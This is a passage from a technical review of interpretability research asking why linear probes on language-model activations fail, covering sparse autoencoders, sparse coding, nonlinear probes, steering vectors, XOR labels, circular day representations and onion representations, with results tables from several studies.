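They also tested eight tasks on texts that differed from the training texts. For three tasks they changed the language, for three they altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and for two they used harder versions. Logistic regression performed better overall than the SAE probe. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE entry had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones (chance is 0.5). It was active for the English phrase but not for the French translation.

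This error seems to come from an entry narrower than its label, not from interference. The entry covered "living room" only in English, while the label covered the phrase in any language. Even a perfect dictionary could have such an entry, because it is useful for a model to represent English words separately from their meaning. So recovering the model's concepts doesn't guarantee that any one of them matches the concept a researcher has in mind.

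Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether the SAE probes relied on irrelevant entries. They had a language model rank eight entries by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. Removing them raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, much less than the earlier drop. They concluded that most of the loss came from the entries themselves.

They present the study as one data point about SAEs rather than a judgment of the whole approach, and they allow that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. The results on wide margins make this plausible, since a linear probe can predict a wide-margin label without recovering any individual concept.

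### Does sparse coding do better?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues accept these results but argue that the failure of SAEs doesn't show that a linear readout is enough. In their simulations, SAEs learned poor dictionaries and their encoders picked the wrong concepts. A linear probe can outperform such codes and still fall far short of the best performance possible from the same activations.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't show whether a better sparse method would beat linear probes on a language model. To test this, they applied their dictionary-learning method, DL-FISTA, to eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. They trained the same kind of logistic classifier on the raw activations, on SAE codes and on DL-FISTA codes, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

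The smaller model was Pythia-70M, with 512 neurons in the layer they used and 2,048 dictionary entries. DL-FISTA reached an average accuracy of 92.38%, and the linear probe and the SAE each reached 92.21%. The larger was Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 neurons and 16,384 dictionary entries:

| Gemma-2-2B, accuracy in % | Sparse coding (DL-FISTA) | Linear probe | Top-K SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, set 1 | 96.96 | 96.86 | 95.71 |
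| Biographies, set 2 | 95.53 | 95.28 | 93.55 |
| Biographies, set 3 | 93.47 | 93.11 | 92.21 |
| Amazon reviews | 91.89 | 91.55 | 89.65 |
| Amazon reviews, sentiment | 96.97 | 96.80 | 95.45 |
| Source code | 96.71 | 96.83 | 96.33 |
| News | 94.93 | 94.55 | 94.62 |
| European Parliament | 99.87 | 99.94 | 99.50 |
| Mean | 95.79 | 95.62 | 94.63 |

On both models, sparse coding beat the linear probe by 0.17 percentage points. For Pythia, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 points for sparse coding and 0.16 for the probe, so the lead is about as large as the probe's variation. For Gemma, the standard errors were 0.06 and 0.04, so the lead is about 2.4 standard errors of the difference, which is weak evidence with only three seeds.

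Varying the seed also doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of test texts. The Pythia experiment used 1,000 test texts per dataset. If the Gemma experiment did too, sparse coding's 0.17-point lead amounts to about 14 texts out of 8,000. Two equally good methods that disagree on 2% of the texts would typically differ by about 13. Sparse coding won on six of the eight datasets, but if each method were equally likely to win each dataset, it would win six or more 14% of the time. Its lead over the SAE is more convincing because it averages 1.16 points and holds on every dataset.

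Sparse coding could reliably beat the linear probe without having found the model's concepts, because it gives the classifier 16,384 nonlinear functions of the activations in place of 2,304 raw values. Kutluozen and colleagues showed that a linear classifier can do a lot with enough nonlinear functions, even random ones. Comparing the learned dictionary with a random one of the same size would show whether the learned directions matter.

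Most importantly, these tests withhold no combinations of concepts. The test texts come from the same datasets as the training texts, so the results don't show whether a concept's boundary becomes nonlinear when an unfamiliar combination appears. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that sparse coding is feasible on real activations and that the methods rank as their simulations predicted. In those simulations, though, sparse coding beat the linear probe only when there were about 500 concepts or fewer. Their conclusion that sparse inference is "necessary" under superposition depends on the simulations, because on Gemma a linear probe comes within 0.17 points of sparse coding.

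### Linear and nonlinear probes

A more direct way to look for a bent boundary is to train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations. The nonlinear probe is usually a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers. The study with 113 tasks included MLPs among its ordinary methods, but logistic regression had the best test score more often than any other method.

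Newer studies mostly agree. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. Logistic regression did as well as the simplest linear probe, which uses the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers, and an MLP with 128 hidden neurons brought no meaningful gain over it. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes for direction and orientation were more accurate overall than linear ones, but that comparisons between models and layers came out the same with both.

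An MLP can also outperform a linear probe for reasons other than a curved boundary. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examines whether CLIP, a model that links images and text, represents spatial relations in the activations at the end of a sentence. In an early layer, an MLP scored up to 0.214 on the paper's measure of spatial information. But the same kind of MLP scored 0.218 on a *bag of words*, which records only which words a sentence contains, and logistic regression on the bag of words scored 0.359. Activations in early layers are still close to the individual words, so the MLP may have relied on the words themselves. By layer 10 its advantage had disappeared. The paper concludes that the relation was lost at that position, not hidden in a nonlinear code.

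An MLP can also memorise. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) controls for this by giving each word form a random label, so that "walked" always belongs to the same arbitrary class, and training the same probes on these labels. A probe can learn them only by memorising words. The paper defines

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels,

and subtracts the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP's. Suppose an MLP gets 90% of the real labels and 60% of the random ones right, and a linear probe gets 85% and 40%. The MLP is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 30 points against 45, so memorisation could explain its higher accuracy.

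The small gains from MLPs suggest that most labels tested so far have a nearly flat boundary on familiar texts. They are much weaker evidence against superposition, because gains are often expected to be small under superposition too. In the earlier example with 4,096 neurons and a million concepts, a linear probe was right 99.93% of the time, so a nonlinear probe could have improved accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points.

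An MLP may also have too little data to learn the bend in the boundary, since the boundary can follow a different linear formula for each combination of active concepts. Mishra and colleagues trained their probes on 800 question–answer pairs, too few to include most combinations even once. Finally, equal scores can mean that the activations have lost some information about the concept, as in the 120-degree example with three active concepts.

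### Why a probe fails on new texts

A probe that works on familiar texts can fail on new ones for reasons unrelated to nonlinearity. Mishra and colleagues measured three kinds of change separately. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical exam questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, a clinician's shorthand and casual internet language. They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions.

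| Change from training to test | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties, same style | about 0.03 |
| New writing style, questions not used in training | about 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU, another benchmark | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, based on Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because Mishra and colleagues reported the layer that did best on the test data for each writing style but kept the layer fixed for the other exams. But format didn't explain the large fall on MedMCQA when they checked by rewriting 100 of its questions in the style of MedQA.

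One possible cause of such a fall is a *spurious correlation*, a cue that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. An SAE entry that was active mainly on punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. When they applied logistic regression to other text, it scored punctuation highest, which showed that it had learned the same cue. A probe can learn such a cue even if every concept has its own neuron.

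The label may also be wrong, or change its meaning between datasets. CoLA contains sentences that linguists' publications mark as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of these sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. A probe that correctly detects bad grammar is marked wrong on every mislabeled sentence. In medical exams, an "incorrect answer" may be an obvious mistake in one dataset and almost right in another. Mishra and colleagues note that MedQA and MedMCQA differ, among other things, in the style of their wrong answers.

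Interference is harder to demonstrate because it depends on the concept directions. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, estimated such directions and tested whether overlaps between them predict errors by the language model itself. For the Spanish prompt "la capital de España es" ("the capital of Spain is"), they represented the fact by the activations for the English version, and the Spanish language by the directions along which activations for Spanish texts vary most. For a combination of n directions a₁, …, a_n, they define

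interference = the largest value over i of (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|.

Raw activations cluster by topic and prompt type, and this clustering would dominate the angles, so Lu and colleagues first subtracted each cluster's average. They then ranked combinations without running the model on them. More overlap was associated with more errors in small networks trained on commands such as "jump twice", in two-step reasoning questions, and in recalling facts in different languages.

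This is some of the most direct evidence that interference matters in language models, but it is correlational. Two concepts may have similar activations because they have similar meanings, and a model might confuse them for that reason even if it had more than enough neurons. Overlap between representation vectors also doesn't always cause interference, as the example adapted from Garg and colleagues showed. The measure therefore assumes that the network reads a concept along roughly the same direction that represents it.

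Retraining helps tell these causes apart. If a linear probe does badly on new texts but does well on both old and new texts after retraining on both, the concept is linearly readable and the old training texts gave the wrong direction. If the retrained linear probe still does badly and a nonlinear one does well, the boundary is curved. If both do badly, the activations may no longer encode the concept, the labels may be inconsistent, or the nonlinear probe may need more data.

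### Steering and probing test different claims

Researchers often cite successful steering as further support for the linear representation hypothesis. Garg and colleagues point out that steering draws on linear representation and probing on linear accessibility. If y = Wz, then

y + αw_i = W(z + αe_i),

where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Adding α times a representation vector therefore gives exactly the activations of an input in which concept i is higher by α and every other concept is unchanged. This holds however many concepts there are and however much their directions overlap. A probe for concept i, by contrast, is accurate only if the interference from all the other concepts stays small.

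The equation doesn't guarantee that the model's output changes as intended, because the output also depends on how later layers use the new activations. Raising concept i by α also shifts the reading of any other concept j by α(b_j·w_i), and a large α can produce activations unlike those of any real text.

Steering along a probe vector can have side effects even without superposition. In the example with dogs and French, the dog probe was (1, −0.75). Adding this vector to the activations raises the dog value by 1.56 but lowers the French value by 0.94, because

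(1, −0.75) = 1.56·(1, 0) − 0.94·(0.6, 0.8).

Adding the representation vector (1, 0) raises only the dog value.

Common steering methods avoid this by estimating a representation vector as the difference between the average activations on texts with and without a concept. Under y = Wz, this difference is the sum of all representation vectors, each weighted by how much the average value of its concept differs between the two groups. If only one concept's average differs, the result is a multiple of its representation vector. But if the concept is dogs, and the texts about dogs are also more often in French, the result includes some of the French vector, and collecting more texts of the same kind won't remove it.

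Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tried to predict when such vectors work. They used six language models and 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability by how fast the model's preference for the desired answer grows as they add more of the vector. The best predictor was a *signal-to-noise ratio*, the squared length of the difference vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76.

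To find out why, they simulated activations in superposition with known directions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions, but only −0.33 with the number of other active concepts and −0.01 with the largest overlap between any two directions. This fits the equation for steering, which doesn't require small overlaps, although the simulation measured only the direction, not any effect on behaviour.

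Much of the 0.91 follows from averaging. Let s be the ratio for the true difference between the groups. With n independent texts in each group, the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is about

ns/(1 + ns).

For s = 0.05, the cosine is 0.71 with 20 texts per group and 0.95 with 200. The simulation draws the other concepts the same way for both groups, so they add only random error. Real groups can also differ systematically in other concepts, and the ratio can then be high even though the vector points in the wrong direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their results on language models are correlational and don't show why a vector works.

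A difference of averages can miss a concept. Suppose a concept's value is always 0 in one group and equally often 1 and −1 in the other. The averages are equal, so the difference vector doesn't capture the concept. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev et al., 2026) proves that random nonlinear functions of the activations can capture such differences in spread, provided that the total difference in variance is large enough relative to the difference in averages. Although the paper presents the problem as a consequence of superposition, it also arises with one concept and one neuron, because "far from zero in either direction" isn't a linear label even in concept space.

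*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes as sources of steering directions. It collects several directions by repeatedly training a probe and removing the direction the probe used. On Llama-3-8B, logistic and MLP probes gave similarly effective steering for most personas, but the MLP directions amplified a persona that answers in Chinese about 50% more than the logistic directions did. This result doesn't show that the boundary for Chinese is nonlinear, because good probing directions and good steering directions can differ.

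*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong one, that all or nearly all concepts are. Successful steering of selected concepts supports the weak hypothesis, but it doesn't show that a linear probe could read those concepts in every combination.

### The missing experiment

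Testing the bent-boundary claim requires natural text with known concepts and a readout trained without some combinations of those concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that no public benchmark supports such a test and leave it to future work. The medical specialties come close, but the held-out specialties did not appear in training with either correct or incorrect answers, so training would not lead a probe to treat them as evidence for either label. In the simulations, by contrast, half of the other concepts occurred in training only when concept 1 was absent.

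Researchers already run such tests on images, where they can render every combination of shape, colour and position. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* reports results for linear probes trained on 10% of all combinations and tested on another 10%. The probes did better on unseen combinations when a model's activations were closer to a sum of separate concept vectors. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses nonlinear probes, which also struggled with unseen combinations and improved as the training set covered more combinations. This agrees with the geometric argument that a flexible boundary can take any shape where there are no training examples.

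Product reviews would suit a similar test on text, because star ratings give a graded measure of how favourable a review is. Graded values matter because, in the 120-degree example with two active concepts, the bend did no harm when values were only 0 or 1. The training set could contain reviews with every rating for most products but only unfavourable reviews of kitchenware, and the test set would contain kitchenware reviews with every rating. The readout would be trained without favourable kitchenware reviews, although the language model's own training data will have included some.

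The test needs at least four readouts:

- a linear probe trained without favourable kitchenware reviews
- a linear probe trained on equally many reviews that include them
- a nonlinear probe trained on the same complete set
- a classifier on sparse codes, trained without them, with a dictionary learned from unlabeled text

If only the first linear probe fails, a linear readout can identify favourable reviews well, but the incomplete training set didn't reveal it. If the linear probe trained on complete data also falls clearly short of the nonlinear one, the boundary is bent. If the sparse codes beat the first linear probe on the withheld reviews, their advantage in the simulations carries over to a language model. The test set would have to be large enough to detect realistic differences. For example, if two readouts disagree on 5% of the reviews, then with about 1,100 test reviews, a two-percentage-point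 difference in accuracy is three standard errors.

Withholding a single combination wouldn't be enough, because the first probe could fail because of an ordinary spurious correlation between kitchenware and bad reviews. Researchers would have to repeat the test with many combinations and check whether the probe's errors grow with the overlap between the concepts' directions, as Lu and colleagues found for the models' own errors.

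## Nonlinear concepts that superposition does not explain

Causes other than projection into too few dimensions can make a label's boundary nonlinear in activation space. Some of these causes apply even when a layer has far more neurons than concepts.

### Labels with no flat boundary in concept space

Take two binary concepts, A and B, and the label "exactly one of A and B", also known as *exclusive or*. In concept space, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square:

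| A | B | Exactly one? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

The two positives and the two negatives have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). If a line separated the positives from the negatives, this point would have to be on both sides of it, so no such line exists. The best line classifies three of the four corners correctly.

The exclusive-or of two binary concepts A and B, which is true when exactly one of them is present, is not linearly readable even before the concepts are projected into activation space. The midpoint of the two cases where the label is true is also the midpoint of the two cases where it is false, so no hyperplane can separate them. The projection W is linear and maps midpoints to midpoints, so the two midpoints also coincide in activation space, however many neurons the layer has. The label becomes linearly readable only if the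 network computes a further concept, such as "both A and B", and gives it its own direction. The label is then a linear combination of the three concepts, A + B − 2AB.

Exclusive or would also explain why linear probes on the Othello network did badly at distinguishing black stones from white but well at distinguishing "mine" from "yours". A stone is black if either it belongs to the player whose turn it is or it is White's turn, but not both. If the network represents ownership and turn linearly, no flat boundary separates black stones from white ones.

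A small text classifier that circulates as an AI safety puzzle has similar geometry. It detects eight properties of short texts, such as mentioning food or mentioning a country, with more than 95% accuracy. In one of its layers, which has 64 neurons, linear probes reach an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties but only 0.49 for countries, which is no better than chance. A small MLP reaches 0.99 for countries. The layer has far more neurons than there are properties, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain why the linear probe fails.

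The network stores countries along the food direction. The projection onto this direction is positive for texts about food and negative for the rest, and it is close to zero if the text mentions a country. As a simplified version, suppose it takes these values:

| | No country | Country |
|---|---|---|
| No food | −2 | −1 |
| Food | 2 | 1 |

The country texts lie in the middle when projected, with the other texts on both sides, so no single threshold separates them. The square of the projection does separate them, predicting countries with an AUC of 0.98 in the real network. Food and countries are almost independent in the test texts, so the network isn't relying on a correlation between them.

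This case violates y = Wz for the eight listed concepts, because under that equation a concept adds the same vector whatever else is active. Here, mentioning a country raises the projection by 1 in a text without food and lowers it by 1 in a text with food. The network may have been trained to behave this way, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training has this result. Deliberate training can produce it. In a follow-up experiment, a second network was trained so that a linear classifier could barely detect countries. The linear classifier's AUC was 0.52, while an MLP's was 0.97.

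### Concepts that need several dimensions

A concept can also be hard to read linearly because its values don't lie along a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such concepts in language models. They call a multi-dimensional concept *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds with one axis each are an example of parts that are never active together. Points spread around a circle are *irreducible*, because each coordinate constrains the other and no line contains a substantial share of the points.

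Real activations meet such definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measure two quantities. The first is the mutual information between the two coordinates (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), minimised over all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that lie within a narrow band around any line. The first should be high and the second low for an irreducible concept.

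Engels and colleagues searched for candidates with SAEs. To reconstruct a circle from only two dictionary entries, an SAE would need both active at almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so it tends to learn many entries that point in similar directions. They therefore grouped the entries of a GPT-2 SAE by cosine similarity into 1,000 clusters. In three clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, respectively, lay on circles in the right order. A score combining both measures ranked these clusters 9th, 28th and 15th. Most other high-ranking clusters had no obvious interpretation, and the researchers don't know whether this is because such concepts are rare or because their method misses them.

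Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" test whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would, even though it also has the circles.

Engels and colleagues then changed the activations at the word "Monday". They fitted a linear map from the activations to a circle, moved the activation's point on the circle to the position of another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about that day. When they moved the point to other places inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

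If a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, a linear probe along Wednesday's direction gives 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold detects Wednesday perfectly. A line also separates the weekend from the other five days. But if we number the days from 1 to 7, the best linear probe explains only 66% of the variance in the number, and no line separates even-numbered days from odd-numbered ones. Adding neurons changes neither limit as long as the days stay on the circle.

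The circle is still compatible with y = Wz if the day has two coordinates in z, the cosine and sine of its angle. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. They object only to the claim that every concept is one-dimensional.

#### A circle or seven points?

Ordinary superposition could also explain the circle. The seven days could be separate concepts that share two dimensions because a text usually activates only one at a time. In Prieto and colleagues' small networks, the months formed a circle for statistical reasons alone. If the circle is instead a single continuous concept, the points between the days should also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than plain "Monday" does, and "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday.

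Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced this shift in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*, but they doubt the interpretation. Mentioning a clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along another direction, which separates late from early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

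When a prompt left open whether a flight was on Monday or Tuesday, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's direction, not along the arc between the two days. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the days behave like seven discrete states, but caution that days are already discrete, so concepts such as colour might behave differently.

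Another of their experiments supports the sum in y = Wz. They took 32,799 text excerpts that end in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days by a common vector. Once they subtracted this vector, the typical scatter around each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the circle. This is expected if the representation is additive, since the preceding text should then contribute the same vector whichever day follows.

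#### Curves in superposition

Time and place do vary continuously. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, keeps the sum of concepts but lets each concept follow a curve or surface instead of a straight line:

y = φ₁(z₁) + … + φ_m(z_m) + (everything else).

Here φ_i(z_i) is the vector that concept i contributes when its value is z_i. Modell's method searches for functions of a concept's value that a linear probe can predict well. For a release year, such a function could be the year itself or "how close the year is to 1975". The method then estimates the direction that goes with each function. If f₁, f₂ and so on are these functions and u₁, u₂ and so on their directions, then

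φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

This is again a weighted sum of fixed directions, but each concept has several coordinates. They can all be active at once, so k can be much larger than the number of concepts in a text, and a linear readout needs correspondingly more neurons.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. In the middle of the network, the best-predicted function of the date was nearly the date itself, but other functions singled out individual decades. If the dates lay on a straight line, no single threshold could isolate the 1970s, because they fall between the 1960s and the 1980s. A flat surface can separate the middle stretch of a curve from both ends, so bending a concept's path can make more labels linearly readable. The decades weren't sharply separated, though,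 since a linear probe explained only 34% to 44% of the variance in the decade functions on test data.

Adding a chosen year's vector to a title's activations made the model more likely to name a release date near that year, which suggests that the model uses the curve. The method assumes that a concept's value is independent of everything else in the text. If older titles are more often songs, for example, the estimated curve will include part of the direction for songs.

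### Positions stored by size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a different kind of readout problem. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. A GRU is a type of recurrent network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps what it has read in a single activation vector.

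The smallest networks gave each symbol one direction and marked its position by *size*. For example, let the symbols a and b have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the first, second and third positions have the sizes 1, ½ and ¼. The sequence a, b, a then becomes

1·(1, 0) + ½·(0, 1) + ¼·(1, 0) = (1.25, 0.5).

The larger coordinate belongs to a, so a comes first. Subtracting its contribution leaves (0.25, 0.5), so b comes second. Subtracting (0, 0.5) leaves (0.25, 0), so the third symbol is a. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation* because the decoder has to peel off one layer to reach the next. A linear probe can't detect whether the second symbol is a, because it is a when the first coordinate is 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 or 1.75, but not when the coordinate is 0, 0.25, 1 or 1.25.

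Csordás and colleagues tested which scheme a network used by changing one or more symbols in its activations and checking whether it repeated the altered sequence correctly. One intervention was designed for networks in which each position has its own set of dimensions, and another for networks in which each pair of neighbouring symbols does. The onion intervention subtracted the old symbol's vector from the activations and added the new symbol's, both scaled for the position.

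| Neurons | Separate positions | Neighbouring pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

At 64 neurons, only the onion intervention worked. Without the learned position-dependent scaling, its success fell to 21%. Linear and MLP probes that predicted the whole sequence at once also failed at this size, while a probe that peeled off the symbols one by one was about 98% accurate. In the large networks, the onion intervention succeeded even though the positions had separate dimensions, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion representation.

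Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the claim that networks represent all concepts as directions. But y = Wz still holds in the simplified example. If "a in first position", "a in second position" and so on are separate concepts, their representation vectors are (1, 0), (½, 0) and (¼, 0), and the activations are sums of them. The problem is that these vectors are parallel, like the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the section on worst-case proofs. Per-sample sparse inference would also fail. Given (0.25, 0), it would return "a in first position" with the value 0.25, because the correct answer, "a in third position" with the value 1, has a larger sum.

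A shortage of dimensions probably contributes to the onion representation, since the task has 270 combinations of symbol and position, and larger networks could do the task without it. But the representation also depended on how the rest of the network would read it. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks of the same sizes that didn't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. These networks couldn't peel off symbols one at a time, and they learned linear representations.

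### Is there one true list of concepts?

We need a list of concepts before we can ask whether a boundary is flat in concept space. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) doubts that a network has a single correct list. He accepts that networks represent some concepts as directions, but rejects the strong hypothesis that a long enough list of such directions, each with a simple meaning, would completely describe what a network computes.

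One of his objections is that everyday concepts have no natural level of detail. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. A network that represents three colours and three shapes might have six concepts, but an SAE with enough dictionary entries could learn nine, one for each coloured shape. In the limit, it could learn one entry for every input.

The choice of concept list affects how we diagnose a failed probe. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, and the activation for each coloured shape is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. The label is "a red square or a blue circle". If the concepts are the three colours and three shapes, the label has no flat boundary in concept space, because a red square and a blue circle have the same average as a red circle and a blue square. If the concepts are instead the nine coloured shapes, the label is the sum of two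 coordinates, so its boundary is flat. But the nine representation vectors span at most five dimensions, and projecting into them makes the boundary nonlinear. The activations are identical and the same linear probe fails in both cases, but superposition explains the failure only under the nine-concept list.

So "linear in concept space" has a definite meaning only for a stated list of concepts. Lee and colleagues likewise argue that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, concepts and evaluation data. Some lists are still more useful than others. With six concepts, one can predict the activations for a red square from those for other red shapes and other squares, but with nine, one has to have seen a red square first.

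Smith also objects that a network may have knowledge without representing it in any one place. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he points out that a chess program could move its knights correctly through many parts working together, without any activation that stands for the rule. A probe for the rule would then fail for reasons unrelated to the shape of a boundary.

In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that its title would have been better with "is wrong" in place of "could be wrong". In the discussion below the essay, he argued that if a true list existed, sufficiently wide and well-tuned SAEs should converge on it, and that he knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models. Plascencia's simulations weaken this argument. A true list existed in them, but the SAEs failed to recover all of it, so a failure to converge is poor evidence that no true list exists.

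### Telling the causes apart

Once a researcher has fixed a list of concepts, four tests can help identify why a linear probe fails. No study has run all four on a language model. The predictions in the table follow from the geometry, and those for the onion also draw on the results of Csordás and colleagues.

| Test | Projection | Exactly one of A and B | Day number on a circle | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
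| Activate more unrelated concepts | errors grow | fails even with none | fails even with none | errors grow with sequence length |
| Widen the layer and retrain | errors shrink | no change unless the network computes a new concept | no change unless the shape changes | errors shrink |
| Test each concept alone | linear probe works | works for A and for B | fails | works for a single symbol |
| Use a linear classifier on a sparse code | works | fails unless the code has an entry for the combination | works if each day has its own entry | fails |

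A test that adds more active concepts should use ones unrelated to the concept being tested, because correlated concepts can help a linear readout, as in the Wikipedia experiment by Prieto and colleagues.

**Using a wider layer** is the weakest of the four tests. It can't distinguish projection from an onion representation. A wider layer may also compute new combinations of concepts, which would make an XOR linearly readable.

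**Single concepts and combinations.** Researchers can extend this test to check the sum itself. They collect texts with neither A nor B, with only A, with only B, and with both, and compute

y(both) − y(only A) − y(only B) + y(neither)

from the average activations of the four groups. If y = Wz holds and the other concepts have the same averages in all four groups, the result is zero, however crowded the layer is. In the simplified version of the food and country puzzle, it is 1 − 2 − (−1) + (−2) = −2. A nonzero result could also mean that the combination activates a further concept with its own direction, so it shows only that the list is incomplete or that the sum fails.

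Comparing a linear probe with a sparse decoder and an MLP can help identify why the probe does poorly. If both beat the probe, projection is a plausible cause. If only the MLP does, an exclusive or is more likely, provided that the sparse decoder's dictionary is good. If neither does, the information may be missing, or it may have to be read out step by step, as in the onion representation.

An MLP's success is also easy to overrate. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) used linear and nonlinear maps to locate an algorithm's variables in a network's activations. It reports that the nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear maps' scores followed the network's own performance more closely. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did, which suggests that a map can learn the task itself instead of finding the network's solution.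 A sparse decoder that learns its dictionary without labels has less opportunity to learn the task. If it keeps its advantage on combinations missing from the labeled training data, that is stronger evidence for projection than any gain on familiar texts.
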